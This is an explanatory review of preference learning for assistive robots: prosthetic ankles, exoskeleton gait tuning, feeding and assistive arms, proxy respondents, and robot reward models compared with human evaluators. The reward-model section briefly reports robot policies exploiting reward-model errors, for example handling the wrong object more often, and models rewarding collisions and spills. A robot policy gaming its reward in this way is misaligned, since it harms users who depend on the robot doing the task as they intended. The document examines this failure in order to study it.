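In ordinary clinics, wearers rarely get to develop a precise preference. The prosthetists in Shepherd and Rouse's study estimated that 84% of the time, a patient due for a new foot tried only one. A motorised ankle would let the wearer and prosthetist test many settings in one visit, before the wearer commits to a foot.

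### What clinicians and patients worry about

If clinicians are to speak for a patient's future health, they should at least mention it when asked. Gomez-Vargas, Uchenna and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and clinician perceptions, expectations, and usability of ankle exoskeletons*, surveyed 16 clinicians and 27 people with foot drop, a difficulty lifting the front of the foot. An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn over the body to support a limb rather than replace one.

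Gomez-Vargas and colleagues write that many clinicians stressed matching the device to the patient's condition and long-term rehabilitation goals, but by their own count only two written comments mentioned long-term goals. When clinicians ranked what influenced their decisions, 44% put patient preference among the most important factors, while 31% put how well the device works among them.

Patients raised practical problems that a clinician might not notice during an appointment. They asked whether the device would fit their shoes, and one who lived alone worried about putting it on without help. After watching videos of several devices, patients gave them an average usability score of 43.6 out of 100, compared with 54.1 from clinicians. Both scores are below the usual average of 68.

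Nobody in the survey tried an exoskeleton, and 70% of the patients had not heard of them. Their answers are expectations, which could change after wearing the device. Of the 16 clinicians, 11 had worked for five years or less. The survey therefore gives some idea of what each group would look for in an exoskeleton, but it doesn't show how either would judge a real step taken in one.

### Learning a gait from its wearer

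Exoskeleton researchers have gone further and fitted a reward to the wearer's own comparisons. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, did this with Atalante, an exoskeleton that uses 12 motorised joints to walk for someone who cannot. Their algorithm, CoSpar, searched for the most comfortable of 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres.

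CoSpar assumes that each step length *x* has a hidden utility *f*(*x*), which is this wearer's own reward. It also assumes that similar step lengths have similar utilities. Before any answers come in, the correlation between two of them is

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = e^{-(x - x')^2 / 2\ell^2}$$

With ℓ set to 3 centimetres, the correlation is 0.95 for step lengths 1 centimetre apart, 0.61 for 3 centimetres and 0.14 for 6. If the wearer dislikes a 12-centimetre step, CoSpar therefore also lowers its estimate for 13 centimetres, but changes its estimate for 18 centimetres only slightly.

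In each round, CoSpar randomly draws one utility curve from those that fit the answers so far, favouring likelier ones. The exoskeleton then walks with the step length at which that curve peaks. If the answers leave a 60% chance that 14 centimetres is best and a 10% chance that 9 centimetres is, CoSpar tries the first in 60% of rounds and the second in 10%. It therefore tries a wide range of step lengths at first and narrows the range as evidence builds up.

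The wearer then says whether this walk was better or worse than the last one. She can answer that she has no preference, or ask for a longer or shorter step, which CoSpar records as a preference for the suggested length over the one she just tried. It updates its estimates using

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(A) - f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the amount of noise in her judgments. This is very similar to the Bradley-Terry model, with the normal curve in place of the logistic function.

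Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes other methods, which choose the question that would reveal the most about the reward. This reduces the number of questions needed, but the most informative one might involve a gait that the wearer is likely to hate. An annotator would only spend a few seconds watching that gait on video, whereas the exoskeleton's wearer would have to walk that way.

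Three able-bodied volunteers each completed 20 trials. They then walked with the step lengths that CoSpar rated highest, middle and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked the step lengths in the same order as CoSpar, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening at random.

A gait has many settings besides step length, and ten values for each of six settings would make a million combinations. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, kept the search manageable by exploring one random line at a time, each passing through the best gait found so far. Six volunteers did 30 trials each, then compared their predicted favourite with four random gaits. The favourite won 20 of the 24 comparisons, but only one of four for one volunteer. Most volunteers' choices fitted a measure of dynamic walking,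 in which the body partly falls into each step, but one person's fitted a measure of the opposite, so a reward averaged over all six would have suited that person badly.

### Faster tuning, for healthy volunteers

By 2026, these methods could handle more settings in less time. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of comparisons. Wearers can also do the tuning themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people adjusted four timings with a thumbstick and found a setting they liked in about 11 minutes. Their chosen settings reduced the energy they used to walk by 16.6% compared with wearing the exoskeleton without assistance. Moving the timings slightly in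 either direction did not significantly change this reduction, so people were probably choosing partly by comfort.

A wearer's preferred setting can change with walking speed. The wearers in Clites and colleagues' study preferred a softer ankle at their usual pace than when walking faster or slower. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, found that preferences tend to be more alike at similar speeds, so a model can reuse some answers when learning preferences at a new speed. They reanalysed data from nine healthy adults and have not yet tested this during live tuning. Preferences on rough ground are even harder to learn, and *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey of the field, lists them as an open problem.

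*Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (Janwani, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps comfort separate from other goals. It learns one model of the wearer's comfort ratings and another of her energy use. It then finds the settings at which neither can improve without making the other worse, but doesn't choose among them. A prosthetist could add a measure of strain on the natural knee, and the wearer could see how much comfort she would give up to protect it. She would then decide using the prosthetist's evidence, instead of having a formula combine their preferences.

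The volunteers in most of these experiments could walk without the exoskeleton. Atalante's intended users include people like the patients in *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018), who had complete paraplegia and could not stand unaided. Tucker and colleagues expect these users' preferences to differ from those of able-bodied volunteers. A complete spinal injury generally removes feeling as well as movement, so a wearer with one may judge a gait by her balance and the motion of her upper body, and may not notice pressure on her legs. Someone else would need to watch for that pressure, but an able-bodied volunteer's idea of a comfortable step could not replace hers.

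## Assistive robot arms: asking people with paralysis or asking someone in their place

A robot arm can fetch a cup, open a door or bring food to someone's mouth. People with paralysis may have the most to gain from one, but learning a person's preferences can take dozens of answers. Many people with paralysis tire quickly, and some find it hard to speak or press a button. A developer can look for an easier way to ask them, or ask a proxy respondent, such as a caregiver, a clinician or a non-disabled volunteer, to answer in their place.

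### Three ways to ask

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared three ways of asking ten adults with paralysis how a robot should behave. On a measure of independence, the participants averaged 48 out of 91 on the physical part and 34 out of 35 on the cognitive part. They watched videos of a wheeled robot with an arm fetching things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay.

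In the questionnaire, people chose a level for each setting in seven situations. In the pairwise method, they chose between two configurations at a time, and the researchers stopped them after half an hour to prevent exhaustion. In the third method, they watched the task in stages and said or typed whatever they liked.

| | Questionnaire | Pairwise comparisons | Free speech or text |
|---|---|---|---|
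| Average time | 4 min 10 s | stopped at 30 min | 6 min 16 s |
| Answers given | settings for seven situations | about 41 of 153 comparisons | 73 words on average (from 4 to 226) |

People also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard measure with six scales. Free feedback was less of a burden than pairwise comparison on all six. It was less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but took slightly more effort and caused slightly more frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute those last two results to one participant who had just struggled through the pairwise method. They call the reduction in workload significant but report no statistical test.

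The pairwise method was unusually demanding because it called for comparing all 153 possible pairs of the 18 configurations, which would take nearly two hours at 44 seconds per comparison. If a person's choices follow a consistent order, a knockout tournament can find their favourite in 17 comparisons, or about 12 minutes. Shankar and colleagues didn't assume a consistent order because a person might like fast robots and silent robots but be startled by a robot that is both. However, a reward that scores whole configurations can represent that preference without any inconsistency. The experiment shows that comparing every pair is too demanding, but it didn't test methods that select which pairs to compare.

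The questionnaire was the quickest method, and with only three settings it would be hard to improve on. Speaking freely lets a person raise a problem that the questionnaire leaves out. But Shankar and colleagues' system could change only those three settings, so it couldn't act on a complaint about, say, the robot's grip.

### From a remark to a rule

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned each person's remarks into rules. It received a description of the person's condition and equipment, the stages of the task, the permitted settings and a transcript of the feedback. It first sorted the remarks under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard that therapists use to describe what a person can do and what hinders them. For example, if someone said she felt unsafe with the robot on her left, the model put this under values and beliefs.

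The model then wrote a default for each setting, any exceptions, and a reason for each. For one user, the robot was to keep a medium distance by default and a large one when approaching the user's side, because the user disliked having it in their personal space. The model then turned these statements into a decision tree for each setting. The tree for distance might check whether the robot is approaching the user's side, and set the distance to large if it is and medium otherwise. The system has no reward model, so it can't weigh a little more speed against a little less distance. But a user can read a decision tree and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network.

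Language models can give a different result each time, so the system produced ten sets of trees and had another model, GPT-5.1, choose the best-formed set. GPT-5.1 checked, for example, that each question concerned a single observable fact and that every path ended in a permitted setting. It did not check whether the trees matched what the person had said. Two human experts looked for the 42 preferences that the first model had inferred and found all of them in the trees.

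Three occupational therapists then rated the model's reasoning and the finished rules. They generally judged that the rules avoided physical and practical risks and matched the users' stated preferences. In 90% of these ratings, the three therapists were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This is a loose measure of agreement, since it would be 100% if every therapist always answered 4 or 5.

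### How much of the preference is the user's

The shortest feedback was four words long, yet the system produced a full set of rules for that person. Four words can hardly specify speed, announcements and distance for every stage of a task, so the model must have filled in most of the settings itself. This does no harm if the four words meant that everything was fine. But the clinical framework can also lead the model to change settings that a person didn't mention. For example, if a woman says that the robot scared her because it was too fast, the model may infer that she needs to feel safe and keep the robot farther away as well as slow it down.

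The therapists wanted the system to infer more. They criticised it for not adjusting settings to a user's diagnosis before she had commented, and for not automatically reducing the announcements as she grew used to the robot. Users might often welcome these changes, but each would rely on what clinicians expect of patients in general. In Coyne's terms, a therapist can give evidence about the risk of a collision, but the user has the authority to decide how close the robot may come to her within a safe range.

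The participants also reviewed their own rules and mostly approved of them. But they saw no alternative, and a moderate set of rules might please almost anyone. The researchers could have shown each person her own rules and another participant's, without labels, and asked which she preferred. They could also have checked how often each person's decision tree gave the settings that person had chosen in the questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues did not make this comparison, partly because questionnaire answers apply to specific situations, but a decision tree also gives a setting for each situation. They also did not formally test the system without the clinical framework, though they report that early versions without it made serious logical errors.

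Everyone in the study could speak or type. Free feedback therefore helps people who tire easily, but it does not yet help people with severe difficulty communicating. Developers are most likely to use a proxy for this second group.

### How often other people answer

*What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (Mack, McDonnell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 506 papers published between 2010 and 2019 at two leading conferences. Of the 477 papers with user studies, 38 (8%) used proxies, people asked about a disabled person's thoughts, preferences or behaviour in that person's place. Specialists such as therapists and teachers acted as proxies in 25 papers and caregivers in 17, and some papers used both. Proxies appeared in 23% of the papers on autism and in none of those on deafness.

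Disabled people also took part in 32 of the 38 papers, so six relied on proxies alone. Elsewhere, though, Mack and colleagues count 18 papers that had specialists or caregivers in proxy roles and no disabled or older participants. Both numbers are small, but their definition of a proxy does not seem to cover non-disabled volunteers who try a device and give their own opinions, which is common in robotics. Only 14% of the papers concerned physical disabilities, so the rate for robot arms could be quite different.

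Most papers did not explain why they used a proxy. Those that did mentioned sparing disabled participants the effort or getting around communication difficulties. Mack and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether a proxy is justified or merely easier than learning to communicate in a way that suits the participant.

### What caregivers and patients want from an arm

Petrich, Jin and colleagues write in *Assistive arm and hand manipulation* (2021) that caregivers tend to want robots to help with essential tasks such as taking medication, while patients would rather have help picking up dropped objects and with leisure. If this is right, a developer who asked only caregivers could build an arm for the wrong tasks.

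Petrich and colleagues support this claim with only a 1994 summary of surveys about users' priorities and a 2012 study of robots that could help older adults stay in their homes. They give no figures and do not say whether caregivers and patients ranked the same list of tasks. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) mention a survey in which 21 older adults themselves favoured robot help with housekeeping and medication reminders. Interest in help with medication may therefore depend as much on the respondent's age as on whether they give or receive care.

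Petrich and colleagues also report that 67 people answered a survey before receiving a robot arm and again after using it, and that their priorities shifted from leisure towards work. Their source is a 2013 literature review, so this account is third-hand. They do not report how large the shift was or how long people had used the arm. If the finding holds, even end users can misjudge their preferences when a developer asks before they have lived with the arm, because they have to guess what they will want later.

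Someone who has never used an assistive robot arm could easily guess wrong about what she would want it to do, because the arms are slow. Petrich and colleagues report that a person takes 1.4 seconds on average to reach for something, while assistive robots in published research take 40 to 90 seconds. Users adapt by choosing food and drink that the arm can hold still in front of them, such as a snack bar or a drink with a straw. A person without that experience might ask for an arm that can feed her cereal, without realising how long a bowl would take.

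Measuring performance does not establish what users want either. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* tested an arm that used a camera to help users steer it. The help reduced mental workload and improved performance for many of them, but their preferences were mixed. A clinician who chose the better-performing system on a user's behalf would sometimes have chosen the one the user liked less.

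### Differences among people who need help eating

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had a robot arm feed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. In one version, the user told the robot how to spear the fruit, how to angle the fork and when to bring it to their mouth. In the others, the robot made one of these decisions, and the researchers sometimes had it make a mistake. The participants had no significant preference for any version, and neither did eight others who watched a video of the robot feeding an actor. With so few people, the study could have missed a real preference.

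The degree of impairment seemed to matter more. The six people with greater limitations rated the robot significantly more useful than the four with milder ones did, and scored it higher on questions about control, effort and daily use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expect more of a robot. The finding is tentative because the groups were small and the analysis appears to have treated each person's repeated ratings as independent. If it is right, one disabled person may be a poor proxy for another, since someone who can still move his arms a little might see little value in a robot that another person would use at every meal.

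The situation also affected people's answers. They preferred to control the robot by voice when eating alone and through a screen when eating with someone else. A proxy would need to know whether the user was eating alone as well as what she liked.

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help eating and collected 46 types of request. Caregivers could join the interviews, and the paper does not separate their contributions. The requests often conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was close to their head, while another, who had a breathing tube, needed to eat slowly. Someone else wanted the robot to make more decisions during social meals, but another participant felt that pressing a switch and waiting would take away their control.

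The resulting robot, FEAST, lets users change its behaviour in ordinary language. A language model, GPT-4o, turns each request into a change to the robot's settings or an added step, such as waiting for a gesture. Software rejects any change outside the limits the developers have set. Users can ask for anything, but the developers decide which requests the robot can carry out. It can handle 36 of the 46 types of request.

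The language model also makes mistakes. A woman with multiple sclerosis asked to signal the end of a sip by pressing a button, and the model applied the change to the fork and the face wiper as well. She found the error by asking the robot about its settings and corrected it after several attempts. A user who tires easily might have given up, and the developer could then have mistaken the uncorrected settings for that user's preference.

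### What people learn by eating with the robot

Jenamani and colleagues tested FEAST at home with this woman and a man with a spinal cord injury. Both had helped develop it, and each ate three meals. The woman had set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing on its own, but during a meal with company she kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. She said she would set a much longer wait next time. The robot also mistook her leaning forward to drink for a nod and took the cup away too soon, which was why she wanted the button.

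To look beyond these two users, the researchers asked an occupational therapist to invent ten realistic situations and adjust the robot for each. The therapist rated every adjustment a complete success and preferred the adjusted robot all ten times. This is good evidence that a newcomer can work the controls, but much weaker evidence that the results would suit patients, because the therapist both imagined each need and judged whether the robot had met it. Even an experienced therapist would probably not have thought of the countdown or the mistaken nod.

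Preferences can also change for reasons other than learning about the robot. People in the interviews expected their wishes to vary with their energy during the day and with the progress of their illness. A caregiver who knew a user's preferences perfectly last year could be wrong about them now, and so could a reward model trained on the user's own answers from that time.

### Volunteers in a wheelchair

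Non-disabled volunteers are easier to recruit than people with paralysis. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) used them to teach a feeding robot when to offer the next bite. Fourteen volunteers sat in a wheelchair with two straps restricting their movement, while sensors recorded their head movements and throat vibrations. Six controlled the robot's approach with a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly controlled it, watching for chewing, talking and glances as a caregiver would. The data from those eight therefore reflected the researcher's judgment of when they wanted to eat.

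From the sensor readings, the model predicts the number of seconds until the next bite, *ŷ*. The robot moves towards the mouth when

$$\hat{y} \le \tau$$

and stops otherwise. The threshold τ sets how assertive the robot is. If the model predicts a bite in seven seconds, a robot with a threshold of six waits and one with a threshold of eight moves forward.

Fifteen other non-disabled volunteers tested the system with the threshold fixed at six seconds, the middle of five levels. Overall, 87% ranked it above a robot that waited for an open mouth and one that offered food every 45 seconds. The two people who had tried FEAST at home then tested the new system and liked it too, but the man used the least assertive level and the woman the most assertive. She had tried three levels before choosing, while he had tried only one and might have been happy with others.

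This divides the work sensibly between volunteers and users. Hardly anyone wants another forkful while still chewing, and volunteers can teach a robot that. How eager the robot should be is a matter of taste, and the user can set it herself. Straps can't reproduce everything that might affect her choice, such as weak swallowing or years of being fed by other people. The woman complained that some caregivers lift the fork while she is still chewing or offer her a bite while she is talking. She is only one person, but her complaint is about what a developer would ask a caregiver to judge.

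Canal and colleagues also tested robots on people without disabilities. The robots fed them from an empty spoon, fitted a shoe and helped them into a jacket, and the participants could pretend to have an injured ankle. Most could tell when a robot was following the preferences they had chosen, and they were more satisfied when it did. Volunteers without disabilities can judge whether the settings make a noticeable difference, but they could only guess when the researchers asked whether such robots would benefit people who depend on care.

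When people can't use a study's usual method, researchers can sometimes change the method instead of asking someone else. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six disabled people to design a robot for eating in restaurants. Designers usually sketch such scenes by hand, which many of the participants could not do, so the researchers built a tool that drew what participants described aloud. One woman's caregiver helped her understand the scenarios, which is different from answering for her. The woman said that in restaurants she often takes her food home and usually orders only a drink, which an observer might have taken to mean that she wasn't hungry.

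### Measuring how well a proxy knows the user

None of these studies had a user and a proxy separately judge the same robot behaviour, as wearers and prosthetists did with the same prosthetic ankle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a difference between two groups of disabled people, and the surveys that Petrich and colleagues cite may have asked caregivers and patients different questions. Developers have reason to expect proxies to disagree with users, because caregivers have a different viewpoint and volunteers have healthy bodies, but they cannot tell from this how much disagreement there will be.

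To measure it, researchers could show a user and her caregiver the same pairs of robot movements and ask the caregiver to predict the user's choices. The user should judge each pair twice, on different days, to show how consistent she is. Suppose she agrees with herself on 82% of the pairs, as she would if she gave her settled answer 90% of the time. If the caregiver matches 70% of her answers and knows her settled preference in a share *p* of the pairs, then

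$$0.9p + 0.1(1 - p) = 0.7$$

so *p* is 75%. The caregiver is wrong about a quarter of the user's settled preferences, not the 30% that the raw figures suggest.

More answers from the proxy would not correct these mistakes. Suppose a user of the robot that hands over a cup chooses the fast movement 30% of the time. If she judges only ten pairs, there is an 85% chance that most of her answers will favour the slow movement and a 5% chance that most will favour the fast one. If her caregiver believes that she likes speed and chooses the fast movement 60% of the time, there is a 97% chance that most of 100 answers from the caregiver will favour the fast movement. A few answers from the user would be a better guide than many from her caregiver, even though answering tires her.

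### When a proxy is defensible

A proxy's answers are easiest to justify when the user cannot answer even with a method adapted to her. People who know her well can then interpret signs such as her turning away from the spoon. A proxy is also reasonable when the question is about a fact the user may not know, such as whether a faster pace would raise her risk of choking, or when she has chosen the person to speak for her. If she can answer but tires quickly, a caregiver can suggest the first settings, and she can accept or change them. Judging one proposed distance takes far less effort than comparing 18 configurations. A developer could also collect a few answers from each of many users and combine them, but would then have to decide which users are alike.

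The wording of the question also matters. A caregiver asked which movement is better may give her own opinion, and she has an interest in the answer, since a quicker meal leaves her more time for other work. If she is asked which movement the user would choose, her answer is evidence about the user's wishes. Mack and colleagues recommend collecting answers from both people, or letting the disabled person confirm or correct the proxy's answers.

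Developers should also record who gave each answer, so that the user's answers can replace the caregiver's as the user gets to know the robot. Otherwise the caregiver's answers may outnumber the user's for as long as the robot is in use.

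## General-purpose reward models for robots, tested against human evaluators

An arm that feeds people does only one task, but developers also want robots that attempt any task someone describes, and a reward model that can judge all of those tasks. The model takes a video of the robot and an instruction, such as "pour the nuts from the red cup onto the plate", and returns a score. Developers can use the scores to train a policy, choose between planned movements, or discard bad recordings, without recruiting people to judge each new task.

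Many general-purpose reward models for robots never learn from end users' preferences. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods. Some judge whether a task is finished, some estimate progress, and others compare two attempts or predict how much time is left. The training labels often come from the timing of recorded demonstrations, marks for success and failure, or a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Liang and colleagues describe human annotation as sparse, though it captures qualities that the other labels miss.

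Preference pairs can be labeled without any human preferences. In *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored robot videos for progress from 1 to 5 and also judged which of two videos was better. In about 20% of the pairs, it preferred the video it had scored lower. Wang and colleagues changed the scores to fit the comparisons because the comparisons agreed better with human experts' rankings. They used the experts to check the AI labels but did not consult the people a robot might work for.

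### Turning elapsed time into a reward

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, describe a reward model that learns progress from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot completing a task under human control. If a demonstration has *T* frames, the model learns to give frame *t* a score of *t*/*T*. A policy then trains on that score, plus a bonus *b* for success:

$$R(o_{1:t}, z) \approx \frac{t}{T}, \qquad r_t = R(o_{1:t}, z) + b \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success at } t]$$

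Here *o*<sub>1:t</sub> is the video up to frame *t*, *z* is the instruction, and 𝟙 is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Six seconds into a ten-second demonstration, the label is 0.6. The labeling doesn't require human judgment, although in Zhang and colleagues' experiments a human supervisor, who had to reset the scene anyway, decided when the robot had succeeded.

Suppose the task is to lift the lid off a bowl and put it on the table. Six seconds into the demonstration, the lid is in the air, halfway to the table. Another robot moves its lid to the same point but knocks over the bowl on the way. Most of the picture still matches the demonstration at six seconds, so the model may well score it about 0.6, and higher as the lid approaches the table. Every demonstration was a success, so the model never learned from the labels that a toppled bowl matters.

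Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They train the model to give zero reward to videos that don't match the instruction. They also play sections of the demonstrations backwards and label them with falling rewards, so that a robot loses reward when it lets go of a cup it has just grasped. But a collision doesn't look like a successful demonstration played backwards.

Progress labels also leave out how people like a task done. If a robot arm takes four seconds to hand over a cup in one demonstration and eight in another, both sets of labels run from 0 to 1, and neither records which handover the user liked. With one frame per second, the rewards add up to 2.5 for the fast handover and 4.5 for the slow one. Summing the rewards, as the standard formula for trajectory segments does, would favour the slow handover only because it has more frames.

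### Three reward models against human scores

In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models' scores for real robots with people's scores. They trained the first model by ReWiND's method on a large public collection of demonstrations. The second, GVL, uses a vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score the frames of a video from 0 to 100. The frames are shuffled, so the model can't simply raise the score from one to the next. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model trained further to estimate progress, and it needs a picture of the finished task.

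The human scores came from RoboArena, a project in which people at seven universities test robot policies on the same type of arm (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025, *RoboArena*). Evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100 by how much of the task the robot completed. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts, and sorted the tasks into seven types: picking and placing, pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting, pouring, and using tools.

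For each attempt, the researchers added up the rewards a model gave over time. They then took every pair of attempts at the same task that had different human scores. *Ordering accuracy* is the share of these pairs the model put in the same order as the evaluator, so guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking and placing, in the low or middle 0.6s on reorienting and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on tool use.

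The decline is plausible, since a successful wipe of a whiteboard can look much like a failed one. But there were 427 tasks for picking and placing, only 47 for tool use and 30 for pouring, so small differences between the models on the harder tasks may be due to chance. There is also no figure for how often a second evaluator would have agreed with the first. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If people judging robots agree no more often, 0.77 may be close to the best possible result.

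Adding up the rewards may have caused some of the errors. RoboArena stops an attempt when the robot succeeds or runs out of time. A robot that completes a tenth of the task at each step and finishes in ten steps collects 5.5 points. A robot that gets halfway at the same speed and then stands still until step 30 collects 14. Tian and colleagues don't mention correcting for the length of an attempt. Without a correction, a reward model could score every frame correctly and still rank the failure above the success.

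In a video of Tian and colleagues' own robot, a lid hit the bowl although the instruction said to avoid it, and all three models gave high rewards. In a RoboArena video, nuts spilled outside the plate while the scores from GVL and the ReWiND model kept rising. The researchers conclude that such models systematically reward behaviour that people would reject. That conclusion depends heavily on the videos, because ordering accuracy measures only whether a model ranks attempts correctly, and a model could do that while scoring every attempt too high.

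### Adding examples of failure

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions, which a language model had condensed from the evaluators' comments on each task, made little difference. Adding videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, where the robot might miss the object or grab the wrong one. On pouring and tool use, GVL improved only when the example also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt, and then by about 10%.

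RoboArena has no rewards for individual moments in an attempt, so the researchers had GVL produce them. They asked it ten times to score the same two attempts, kept the scores that agreed with the evaluator about which attempt was better, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. One human preference therefore helped determine a whole series of rewards. The examples came from the tasks the researchers used for testing, so the improvement could be smaller on a new task. The researchers also don't say whether they left the example attempts out of the test.

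If the result holds for other models, a user who tells her robot not to spill may not change its reward much. She might have to point to a spill on video and say how bad it was.

### Researchers as evaluators

RoboArena's evaluators are mostly robotics researchers. The paper credits 17 of its contributors with evaluating policies and thanks five other people for their help. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which they are. The evaluator scores each attempt, chooses the better policy, and explains why. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide for themselves what makes a policy better. For each comparison, evaluators receive a credit they can use to have their own policies tested.

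InstructGPT's labellers and Waymo's raters applied criteria that a company had given them. RoboArena's evaluators have a rule for the score but none for the preference, so they have more freedom than most annotators. They also stand next to the robot and can hear a collision that a camera might miss. But they aren't household users. They give the robot instructions meant to test a policy, including "do absolutely nothing", and they don't have to live with a robot that leaves the drawer half open. In Coyne's terms, they provide good evidence about what a robot can do, but that gives them no authority over how it should behave in someone else's kitchen.

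In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the scores, usually because of how the robot did the task. One evaluator gave two robots equal scores for closing a drawer but preferred the one that went straight to it, because the other had been distracted by some plastic food. Another preferred a robot that put an object down right beside the bowl it had come from, as "the more natural thing to do". A third marked a robot down for "sluggish movements", though a person with a weak grip might have welcomed them.

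How the robots moved hardly affected the accuracy figures. Tian and colleagues based the human ranking on the scores and left out pairs with equal scores, which removed the cases where two robots got equally far but moved differently. A reward model could therefore reach an ordering accuracy of 1 without learning anything about how the robots moved.

Preferences remain useful for ranking policies, and Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting them along with the scores. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also combines paired trials into a ranking, and can direct robot time towards policies whose order is still uncertain. These rankings show developers which policy their evaluators generally prefer, but an individual household may prefer a different one.

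### Reward models in November 2026

Liang and colleagues published their survey in November 2026 with a benchmark that contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot met each requirement of its instruction and when it undid its own work. The researchers used these marks to test 27 models, which they call evaluators.

The table compares five of these models with a clock, a baseline that scores attempts by elapsed time and doesn't use the video. The first column gives the result of a popular test of whether a model's score rises steadily during successful attempts. The second measures how well the final scores rank attempts by how much of the task the robot completed. In both columns, 1 is a perfect result. The last two columns cover setbacks, the moments when the robot lost progress.

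| Evaluator | Score rises with time | Ranks final results | Setbacks noticed | Alarms that were real setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | no alarms |
| RoboReward, 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

Elapsed time alone scores higher than every reward model on the popular test, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model understands the task. The best models are good at judging final results. When choosing among several attempts at a task, GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder each picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time.

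Judging an attempt as it unfolds is harder. GPT-6.1 Sol detected a quarter of the setbacks when it saw the whole video. It detected 36% when it compared two frames at a time, but two thirds of the setbacks it reported hadn't happened. In one video, a robot returning books knocked over the shelf. Five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their scores, but two finished with higher scores than before the fall. The vision-language models also detected dropped objects far more often than objects put in the wrong place, which look like progress unless they are checked against the instruction. None of the models could report that the camera didn't show enough to judge.

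How much these faults matter depends on how the reward model is used. A developer choosing the best of ten recordings needs only a correct final ranking, but a policy in training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed reward increased successes but also made robots handle the wrong object more often.

The benchmark's labels come from the instruction, so a robot that slams a book onto the shelf gets the same credit as one that sets it down gently. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) does test how a robot carries out a task, by giving a simulated robot the same goal with different preferences about its path or strategy. To keep the scoring automatic, it includes only preferences that people can put into words and software can check. It therefore probably leaves out whether a person feels uneasy when the arm passes close to her face.

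### Letting judges name their own criteria

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, developed a way to learn about manner from people. A judge watches two complete attempts side by side and, instead of saying which is better overall, compares them on several criteria in plain language, such as speed or hygiene. For a criterion *l*, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

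$$P(A \succ B \mid l) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(r(A \mid l) - r(B \mid l)\big)$$

A single reward model built on a vision-language model takes the name of the criterion as input along with the video, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same criterion. Separate reward models for each criterion could not do this.

The researchers score every recorded attempt, good or bad, on each criterion instead of combining the criteria into one reward. They then train the policy to reproduce each attempt when given its scores. To use the robot, someone chooses the scores they want, such as high for hygiene and average for speed. Coyne suggested judging separate qualities separately but left open how to combine the judgments. Here, whoever chooses the target scores decides how to weigh them.

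The toast-plating task shows why a single overall preference can be unhelpful. One robot picked up the toast with its gripper, which was unhygienic, and another used the spatula but dropped the toast. A judge asked which attempt was better might choose either, and the reward model would get no information about the reason. The table compares the method's success rates with those of a policy trained on about as many overall preferences (fewer for the shorts task) and one trained to imitate the original demonstrations and later successful attempts. Each method had 20 attempts per task.

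| Task | Separate criteria | One overall preference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
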